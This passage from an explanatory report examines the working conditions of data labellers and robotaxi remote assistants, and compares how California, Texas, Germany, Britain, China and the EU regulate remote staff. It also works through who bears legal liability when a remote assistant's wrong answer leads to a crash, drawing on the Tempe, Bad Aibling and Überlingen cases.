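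Several of Fairwork's findings bear on label quality. Workers reported that time spent correcting their tasks could go unpaid, although Sama later changed its policy to pay for it. Workers also feared that they would lose their next contract if they complained. Sama also introduced software that sets daily targets from the team's average output. This should prevent wildly unrealistic targets, but a worker who stops to ask about an unclear instruction falls behind colleagues who guess, and a team can raise its own target by hurrying.

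Sama did not let Fairwork visit its sites or survey all its staff, so Fairwork recruited 32 workers through unions, other contacts and a public call. People with grievances were probably more likely to respond. The 32 workers' accounts show that some workers were afraid to raise problems, but not how many. Fairwork also did not measure whether frightened workers label less accurately. They seem likely to, at least when the instructions are wrong and a worker needs to report the error.

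WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers. In the previous month, the women had earned an average of about 21,850 shillings from their main employer, and the men about 26,100. Women also did about 20 hours of unpaid work a month, such as looking for tasks. Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future. The survey was small and voluntary. It took place while Sama was laying off more than 1,000 people, which probably made the answers gloomier.

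Data labellers are not always paid more for harder tasks. Ephantus Kanyugi, a co-founder of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, annotated images, video and maps on monthly contracts before joining the platform Remotasks, where his earnings fell sharply as the tasks became more complex, according to The Gig Work Podcast. A worker in that position has good reason to spend less time on the items that need more. The association's president, Joan Kinyua, told the AI Now Institute (2026) that technology companies treat data labelling as entry-level or temporary work. The association's members want a code of conduct with employment contracts, fair pay and the right to take breaks, the news agency AFP (2025) reported.

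Reports from other countries describe similar problems in less detail. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, says Filipino workers who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars division through Scale AI reported pay below the legal minimum and no health insurance or paid leave. SOMO also cites an Intercept Brasil investigation into a platform, used by Google, that made workers give up the right to collective legal action. The Filipino labellers do a different job from Waymo's remote assistants, so their pay does not show what conditions are like in the assistance centres. Fairwork's assessment did not cover the 1 per cent of Sama's workforce employed through a provider in India.

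Insecurity also affects better-paid raters in rich countries. Contractors earned as little as $14 an hour for reviewing, at high speed, answers from Google's chatbot, then called Bard, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. In April 2025, raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor that works on Google's Gemini, published a letter demanding fairer pay and job security. An organiser told The Nation (2025) that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 such workers across seven to ten contractors.

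GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people that September, after several had complained about differences in pay, AFP reported. Some heard that their project was winding down, while others believed they had been dismissed for complaining, according to Tom's Hardware. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, but the remaining raters saw colleagues lose their jobs after complaining, which could discourage them from reporting a bad guideline.

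### Whether experts do better

As chatbots took on harder questions, AI companies began to hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and rate answers, often for many times a crowd worker's pay. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same rating task before and after a switch from crowd workers to specialists, so the effect on quality is hard to establish. Specialists surely help when a rater needs to know, for example, whether a drug dose is safe, because even a careful crowd worker adds nothing if they have to guess.

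Careful expert labelling can reach low error rates. For *LongBanana* (2026), a test of image-generating software, reviewers made 46,700 judgements against a checklist. The researchers had two people label items independently, settled disagreements, and then audited 5,604 randomly chosen labels, correcting 3.34 per cent of them. Each error also led them to check related labels, which is sensible when mistakes tend to be systematic. But the low error rate may be due as much to this procedure as to the reviewers' expertise, because nobody tested ordinary workers under the same procedure.

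Expertise helps much less when the question is vague. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields decided whether data analyses contained a "major" methodological error. Their agreement was only 0.30 on a statistic similar to kappa. They worked from summaries, and they may have had different standards for what counted as major. If so, a company that paid three such experts to review each item would be taking a majority vote among people who understood the question differently.

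### The worker or the task

Much of the stronger evidence on bad labels points to the design of the task, though careless workers can also produce them, as the useless survey answers on Mechanical Turk show. In the documents that Larson and Leach audited, 1.5 per cent of the résumés had the wrong label, compared with 31.3 per cent of the letters. The collection's creators had never published definitions of its 16 categories. Larson and Leach had to write their own before they could count the errors, and these did not exist for anyone to follow when the collection appeared in 2015.

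A company can use records it already has to tell whether mistakes come from careless workers or from the task itself. Mistakes caused by carelessness will come mostly from a few people and span many types of item, while mistakes caused by the task will cluster on certain items and affect good workers too. Suppose 50 remote assistants give 100 wrong answers in a month. If five people gave 80 of them, the company should retrain or replace those five. If the 100 are spread evenly across the staff but 80 concern school buses, retraining individuals would achieve little, and the company should change the question, the camera view or the time allowed. The company also has to account for how many requests of each type a person handled, since an assistant who gets all the hard cases will make more mistakes.

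The records will not show mistakes that the reviewers share with the staff, so the workers also need a way to challenge the questions they are given. Fairwork found that Sama does not blame workers for errors made by its own labelling software. That rule is useful, and a company could extend it to errors caused by its guidelines. Workers would need a button for reporting an unclear item, paid time to use it, and a reply from whoever wrote the instructions. The reply is the hardest of these to arrange when a vendor employs the workers and its client writes the instructions.

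## Laws and court cases on who may do the work and who answers for errors

Senator Dave Cortese's SB 1246, as first proposed in 2026, set unusually strict limits on who may support a driverless vehicle. It would have stopped Waymo from using its assistants in the Philippines for cars in California. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September lets Waymo keep using them.

### How SB 1246 lost its ratio

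The 24 March version of California's SB 1246 would have required remote assistants, remote drivers and the technicians who go out to stranded vehicles to work in the United States and hold a California driving licence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Robotaxi companies would also have needed at least one remote assistant or driver for every three vehicles at all times, with a penalty of $5,000 for each violation. The 18 May version relaxed the ratio to one person for every five vehicles, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

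Even under the looser ratio, Waymo would have needed 600 people on duty, instead of about 70 worldwide, if all 3,000 of its cars had been on the road in California. Keeping 600 people on duty around the clock takes roughly 2,500 workers on 40-hour weeks.

When discussing how many vehicles each assistant should handle, the Assembly committee cited Bogg and Birrell's finding that people perform best when supervising five to seven vehicles. That experiment tested continuous monitoring, but assistants mostly wait for requests, so it is poor support for a limit on vehicles per assistant.

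The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored the bill. It argued that the San Francisco power cut, and cars that drove over fire hoses and through police standoffs, showed the existing rules were inadequate for so many vehicles. Senator Dave Cortese and the union expected the location rule to reduce latency and the licence rule to ensure that staff knew California's traffic laws. Police, firefighters' and transport workers' organisations also supported the bill, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office. Jobs were also part of the motive, since the legislature's findings mention the displacement of transport workers.

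The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association replied that the state should first see how its new emergency-response rules worked and should not write staffing ratios into law. Opponents also criticized the requirement that a technician reach any incident within ten minutes, pointing out that one stretch of California highway has more than 60 miles between exits. The free-market Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the bill treated remote assistants and remote drivers alike despite "vast differences" between their tasks.

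The Assembly committee also objected that only California residents can get a California licence, so the bill would have excluded Americans in other states from the work. The US Supreme Court has generally been sceptical of such residency rules. The committee added that assistants should not need an American licence because they perform none of the dynamic driving task. This objection is weaker than the one about residency and goes too far, since recognising objects is part of that task.

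The ratio had been removed from the bill by 15 June. The California Assembly Communications and Conveyance Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) lists no ratio among the amended bill's provisions, and notes that the bill still contained a definition of robotaxis that it no longer used.

### What the final law requires

The location rule in the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces, applies only to remote drivers. They must be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California, though not necessarily one issued there. The official digest, available from CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), also mentions only remote drivers. Tesla's remote staff, who may drive, already work in Texas and California.

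The legislature still asserts in its findings that people who provide "remote input" to vehicles must be in the United States. Findings explain a law but don't create duties. A lawyer could use Koopman's argument to claim that assistants are remote drivers. The claim would probably fail, because the law defines the two roles separately and lawmakers removed assistants from the rule.

Instead of setting a ratio, the law requires the company to have enough staff for remote drivers or assistants to respond immediately whenever a vehicle or caller requests support. This addresses the failure in San Francisco better than a ratio would, because it concerns how long cars wait rather than how many people the company employs. But the law does not define "immediately". It also excuses delays when wider telecommunications failures, outside the company's direct control, cut the vehicle's mobile connection.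 The company must secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions that its own analysis predicts, so underestimating demand would lower the requirement.

Enforcement is also weaker than in March. Cities and counties can seek penalties of up to $5,000 when a company fails to send out a technician, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. Neither penalty applies to the location rule or the duty to respond immediately. The company has to certify its own compliance with the duty to respond immediately before the state renews or expands its permit.

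The May version would also have required companies to report every month how many incidents had involved remote staff taking control, and the state would have published the totals. The final law instead requires quarterly statistics on technicians' response times and on how companies handled emergencies, crashes and immobilised vehicles. Companies can therefore still keep the rate of ordinary requests secret. All of these provisions take effect on 1 July 2028.

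### Rules already in force in California and Texas

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its own rules on 28 April 2026, five months before Newsom signed SB 1246, and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Remote drivers now need a state permit. They must have held a licence for three years, have no more than one violation point, and have no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. Companies must also explain how they will prevent fatigue among remote drivers.

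The requirements for remote assistants are much lighter. The California DMV requires companies to train, test and certify them for each type of request. An assistant must hold "a valid driver's license", but the rule does not specify which country must have issued it. Companies must record where each licence was issued, so the department evidently expected some to come from outside California. Companies do not have to explain how they prevent fatigue among assistants, although some assistants work overnight.

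Companies must tell the department how they decide how many assistants to have available. The department can therefore question a company's staffing calculation without imposing the same ratio on every company. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department says it changed its definitions of both remote roles after the industry objected that they did not match SAE International's. The companies that helped write SAE's standard thus also influenced which of their workers need a permit.

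Since 1 July 2026, a separate California law has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have situational awareness of all the company's driverless vehicles on public roads. Nobody can have situational awareness, as psychologists use the term, of hundreds of cars at once, so the state will presumably accept someone who has a good map of the fleet.

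Texas regulates remote staff much less. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a driverless vehicle needs no licensed human while its automated driving system is engaged. The law mentions remote staff only as a "fleet support specialist" whom emergency services must be able to reach. It sets no rules on that person's training, location or hours, and it bars cities from adding any.

Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies to hold a state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, but they obtain it largely by vouching for their own vehicles. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorisation never expires, and the department is unlikely to act unless a vehicle could cause serious injury or death. If a remote assistant's wrong answer led a car to pass a school bus but nobody was hit, the incident might not meet that threshold.

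Federal law could override much of this. Members of Congress introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026, and the version that California's Senate committee examined in April would have pre-empted all state and local laws on autonomous vehicles. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) quotes Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, who predicted that the bill would slice the patchwork of state rules "to tatters". The committee called the bill's passage speculative. California's lawmakers may still have had it in mind when they declared in SB 1246 that licensing drivers is a traditional power of the states. That argument would defend the rule on remote drivers better than the duty to staff an assistance centre.

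### Germany, Britain, China and the European Union

Germany sets unusually high requirements for people who do a remote assistant's job. Since July 2021 its Road Traffic Act has required a *technical supervisor* for vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. This person can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have an engineering or technician's qualification as well as a driving licence. The Act also requires the vehicle to refuse any instruction that would endanger people and to bring itself to a safe stop.

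An engineer probably understands better than most people why a sensor might fail. But the job is mainly to judge a street scene in a few seconds, and no experiment described so far compared engineers with other people at that task. The rule also leaves a company fewer eligible people to hire, which makes it harder to keep enough on duty.

Germany regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. Under it, the remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver and has a driver's duties.

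Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates companies rather than individual workers. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the developer, answers for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the trip. The Act leaves the details of operators' licences to later regulations. A vehicle does not count as self-driving under the Act if a person is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately in the driving, so a company could not use constant human supervision to make up for weak software. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, and the government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

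China has the kind of fixed staffing ratio that California dropped. Under guidelines its transport ministry issued in November 2023, fully autonomous taxis may operate with remote safety officers instead of someone on board if the city government agrees and the taxis stay in designated areas. The company needs at least one officer for every three vehicles, the same ratio that Cortese first proposed. Neither the guidelines nor Cortese's proposal adjusts the ratio for how often the cars request help.

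The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general standard of competence. Organisations that use a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority and support matter most, because even a trained person can't oversee a system effectively with only a few seconds to act and no power to stop it. The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias.

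These duties don't apply directly to driverless cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate approval rules, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules. For other high-risk systems, the duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

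| Rules | People covered | Main requirement | Vehicles per person | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Remote assistants and drivers | Training and certificates; a state permit for drivers | No limit | Adopted 28 April 2026; phased in |
| California SB 1246 | Location and licence: drivers only; response: both | US location for drivers; immediate response to requests | No limit | 1 July 2028 |
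| Texas | "Fleet support specialist" | Reachable by emergency services | No limit | Enforceable from 28 May 2026 |
| Germany, autonomous vehicles | Technical supervisor | Technical qualification and driving licence | No fixed limit | Act: July 2021; ordinance: 2022 |
| Germany, remote driving | Remote driver | Same duties as an ordinary driver | One at a time | 1 December 2025, for five years |
| Britain | Licensed operator (a company) | Oversight of trips; details in regulations | No limit in the Act | Planned for second half of 2027 |
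| China | Remote safety officer for taxis | City approval; designated areas | 3 | November 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Overseers of high-risk AI, but not directly of cars | Competence, training, authority and support | No limit | Originally August 2026 and August 2027 |

### Following one wrong answer

Rules on training and licences do not determine who pays after a mistake. Suppose a robotaxi in Austin cannot detect whether a lane is clear. A remote assistant in the Philippines, who works for a vendor, wrongly answers that the lane is clear, and the car injures a cyclist.

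Traffic law applies only to the robotaxi company. In Texas, the automated driving system is legally the vehicle's operator while it is engaged, and police issue any citation to the company that holds the state authorisation. In California, police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. Neither procedure compensates the cyclist or requires anyone to find out whether a remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

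Texas law is less clear about remote drivers. S.B. 2807 defines a "human driver" as a person *in* the vehicle, so someone who steers from an office is not one. The automated system is not the operator either if the remote driver has switched it off. The state's general traffic code treats whoever drives or physically controls a vehicle as its operator, which would probably cover the Tesla employee who drove into a fence in Austin. Lawmakers could have settled this by defining remote driving.

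The cyclist would probably first seek compensation by claiming negligence. They would have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. A wrong answer from the assistant would not necessarily be negligent, because a careful person might have made the same mistake if the picture was blurred and they had to answer within a few seconds.

A vendor that employs remote assistants is normally liable for their negligence at work. The robotaxi company is not automatically liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but it may be if it kept control over how the contractor did the work. Waymo certifies its assistants, supplies their software and supervises the vendors directly, so it would struggle to argue that it had no control. Judge Ongaya relied on similar facts when he found that Meta was the Kenyan moderators' principal employer,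 though a higher court later set his orders aside.

The cyclist could also argue that the company was negligent in how it designed the job. US judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose a second assistant, paid $20 an hour, could check each answer of this kind in 30 seconds. The check would cost about 17 cents. If it prevented one $5 million injury per million answers, each check would save $5 on average, and the company should have made it. If it prevented one injury per 100 million, each check would save only 5 cents. These numbers are invented, and a full calculation would include the delay to traffic. The result depends on error rates that companies keep secret. A lawsuit could force them to hand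 over those records, but most such cases settle before trial, and the records may then stay private.

Product liability avoids some of these difficulties because the cyclist can challenge the car's design instead of a particular worker's conduct. The worker's answer is a service, so it is probably not a defective product. But the cyclist could argue that the design was defective because the car sent an ambiguous question or acted on a single answer. In Texas, the cyclist would have to show that a safer alternative design was available, such as one that gets a second opinion before the car crosses the lane.

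The EU's new product liability directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and it treats a digital service as part of a product if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. It is uncertain whether such a service includes a person in an assistance centre. The software that sends questions to that person almost certainly falls under the directive, but the person's judgement might not.

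The vendor can discipline the assistant under their employment contract, but that contract gives the cyclist no remedy. The robotaxi company can withdraw the assistant's certificate, and its contract with the vendor may let it recover the damages it has paid. Under Philippine law, the vendor can generally dismiss the assistant for neglect only if the neglect is both gross and habitual, so one mistaken answer would rarely be enough. Employers in most American states, by contrast, can dismiss a worker for a single mistake.

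If the cyclist died, a Texas prosecutor would have to prove a gross departure from ordinary care, not just a mistake, to convict the assistant of criminally negligent homicide. Watching a film might qualify, but misreading a poor picture would not. Texas can claim jurisdiction because the death happened there, but it would need the Philippines to extradite the assistant.

A company can also commit a crime, though prosecutors may find it easier to prove that it lied than that its design was dangerous. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had sent federal regulators a false report about the woman its car dragged in San Francisco. It was charged over the report, not the injury, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine in return for deferred prosecution.

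The border complicates claims against the assistant or the vendor more than claims against the robotaxi company, which the cyclist can sue in Texas. To collect on a judgment against the vendor, the cyclist might have to sue again in the Philippines. Because of such enforcement problems, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended in its 2023 advice on remote driving that Britain ban driving vehicles there from abroad until countries agree on how to enforce the law. This concern applies less to remote assistance if the company that runs the cars has to pay for its assistants' mistakes.

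### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe prosecution

If the law does not make the company pay, the person who gave the answer is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She based the idea largely on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes.

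The best-known test of her idea in driverless vehicles involved a person inside the car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Records showed that her phone had been streaming a television programme, but her lawyers maintained that she was only listening to it.

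The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It found that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. But it also found that Uber had contributed through its poor safety assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers, and failure to guard against *automation complacency*, the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that usually works.

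Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not considered that pedestrians might cross away from a crossing. When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier.

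In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash.

Elish's idea explains the legal outcome better than it explains the crash. It was reasonable to hold Vasquez partly responsible, because she had a brake pedal, a clear duty to watch and enough time to act. But the blame was divided badly, because investigators found several causes, most of them under Uber's control, and Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged.

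A remote assistant would usually have less control and less time than Vasquez did, which should make a prosecution harder. But an assistant is more exposed to blame in one respect, because the company's software stores their name next to a one-word answer, while the poor camera view or confusing question behind that answer may take months to reconstruct. Investigators who see the log first may not look further.

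Courts sometimes place part of the blame on the company that made the system. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using its driver-assistance system had bent down to pick up his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The two cases ended so differently partly because a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court has to find each defendant guilty or not guilty.

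Train dispatchers and air traffic controllers offer closer parallels, because they are not on board the vehicles they direct. In February 2016, two trains collided near Bad Aibling in Bavaria, killing 12 people. The dispatcher had been playing a game on his phone and had let both trains onto a single track. A court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for negligent homicide. A robotaxi operator who was similarly negligent would have little basis for claiming to be a crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

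In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after a Swiss controller told one crew to descend while their automatic warning system was telling them to climb. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The controller was working two stations alone at night, with some of his equipment down for maintenance. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children in the crash killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company, most of them managers, of negligent homicide.

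### Whether the person or the company should answer

Supporters of personal responsibility can point to Bad Aibling. The risk of prison gives a person a strong reason not to play phone games on duty, and a fine paid by the employer might not have the same effect. Licences can serve a similar purpose, because a state that issues permits to individual remote drivers, as California now does, can keep a dangerous driver from moving to another company.

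This argument works for conduct that a person can choose to avoid, but it is much weaker for honest mistakes. Fear of punishment does not make a blurred picture clearer, and it discourages people from reporting their own errors. The Law Commission sensibly recommended that remote drivers should remain responsible for careless driving, but that the company should answer for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection.

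William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman have proposed that the manufacturer should be held responsible as if it were the driver. It would be liable for negligence if the car drove less carefully than a competent human would have. The injured cyclist in Austin would then have to show only that a careful driver would not have crossed into the lane. Who the assistant was, what the vendor's contract said and what the screen showed would matter only in any later dispute between the companies.

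That is the fairest arrangement for victims, and it gives the robotaxi company a reason to improve the questions, the staffing and the vehicle-side check, all of which it controls. However, the company may treat damages as a cost of doing business if injuries are rare, and it can still shift blame to the worker through discipline that no court reviews. Regulators would therefore need to see the records of errors, and workers would need protection when they report errors.

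Under the FAA's existing rules for small commercial drones, a certified remote pilot is directly responsible for each flight. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules, known as Part 108, that would make the company mainly responsible when drones fly beyond the sight of the people in charge of them. The company would hold the permit or certificate and appoint an operations supervisor to answer for the safety of the whole operation. Flight coordinators would monitor the aircraft and intervene when necessary. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need a pilot's certificate from the FAA.

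The proposal reflects how little a coordinator can do about a drone that follows a programmed route. It also removes an outside test of individual competence, so more depends on how well the FAA inspects each company's training. A similar rule for robotaxis would suit remote assistants better than individual licences, because a named person at the company would have to explain its staffing, its questions and its error rates. Remote drivers should continue to need a licence and a clean record, because they steer the car and have much the same control as a driver on board.
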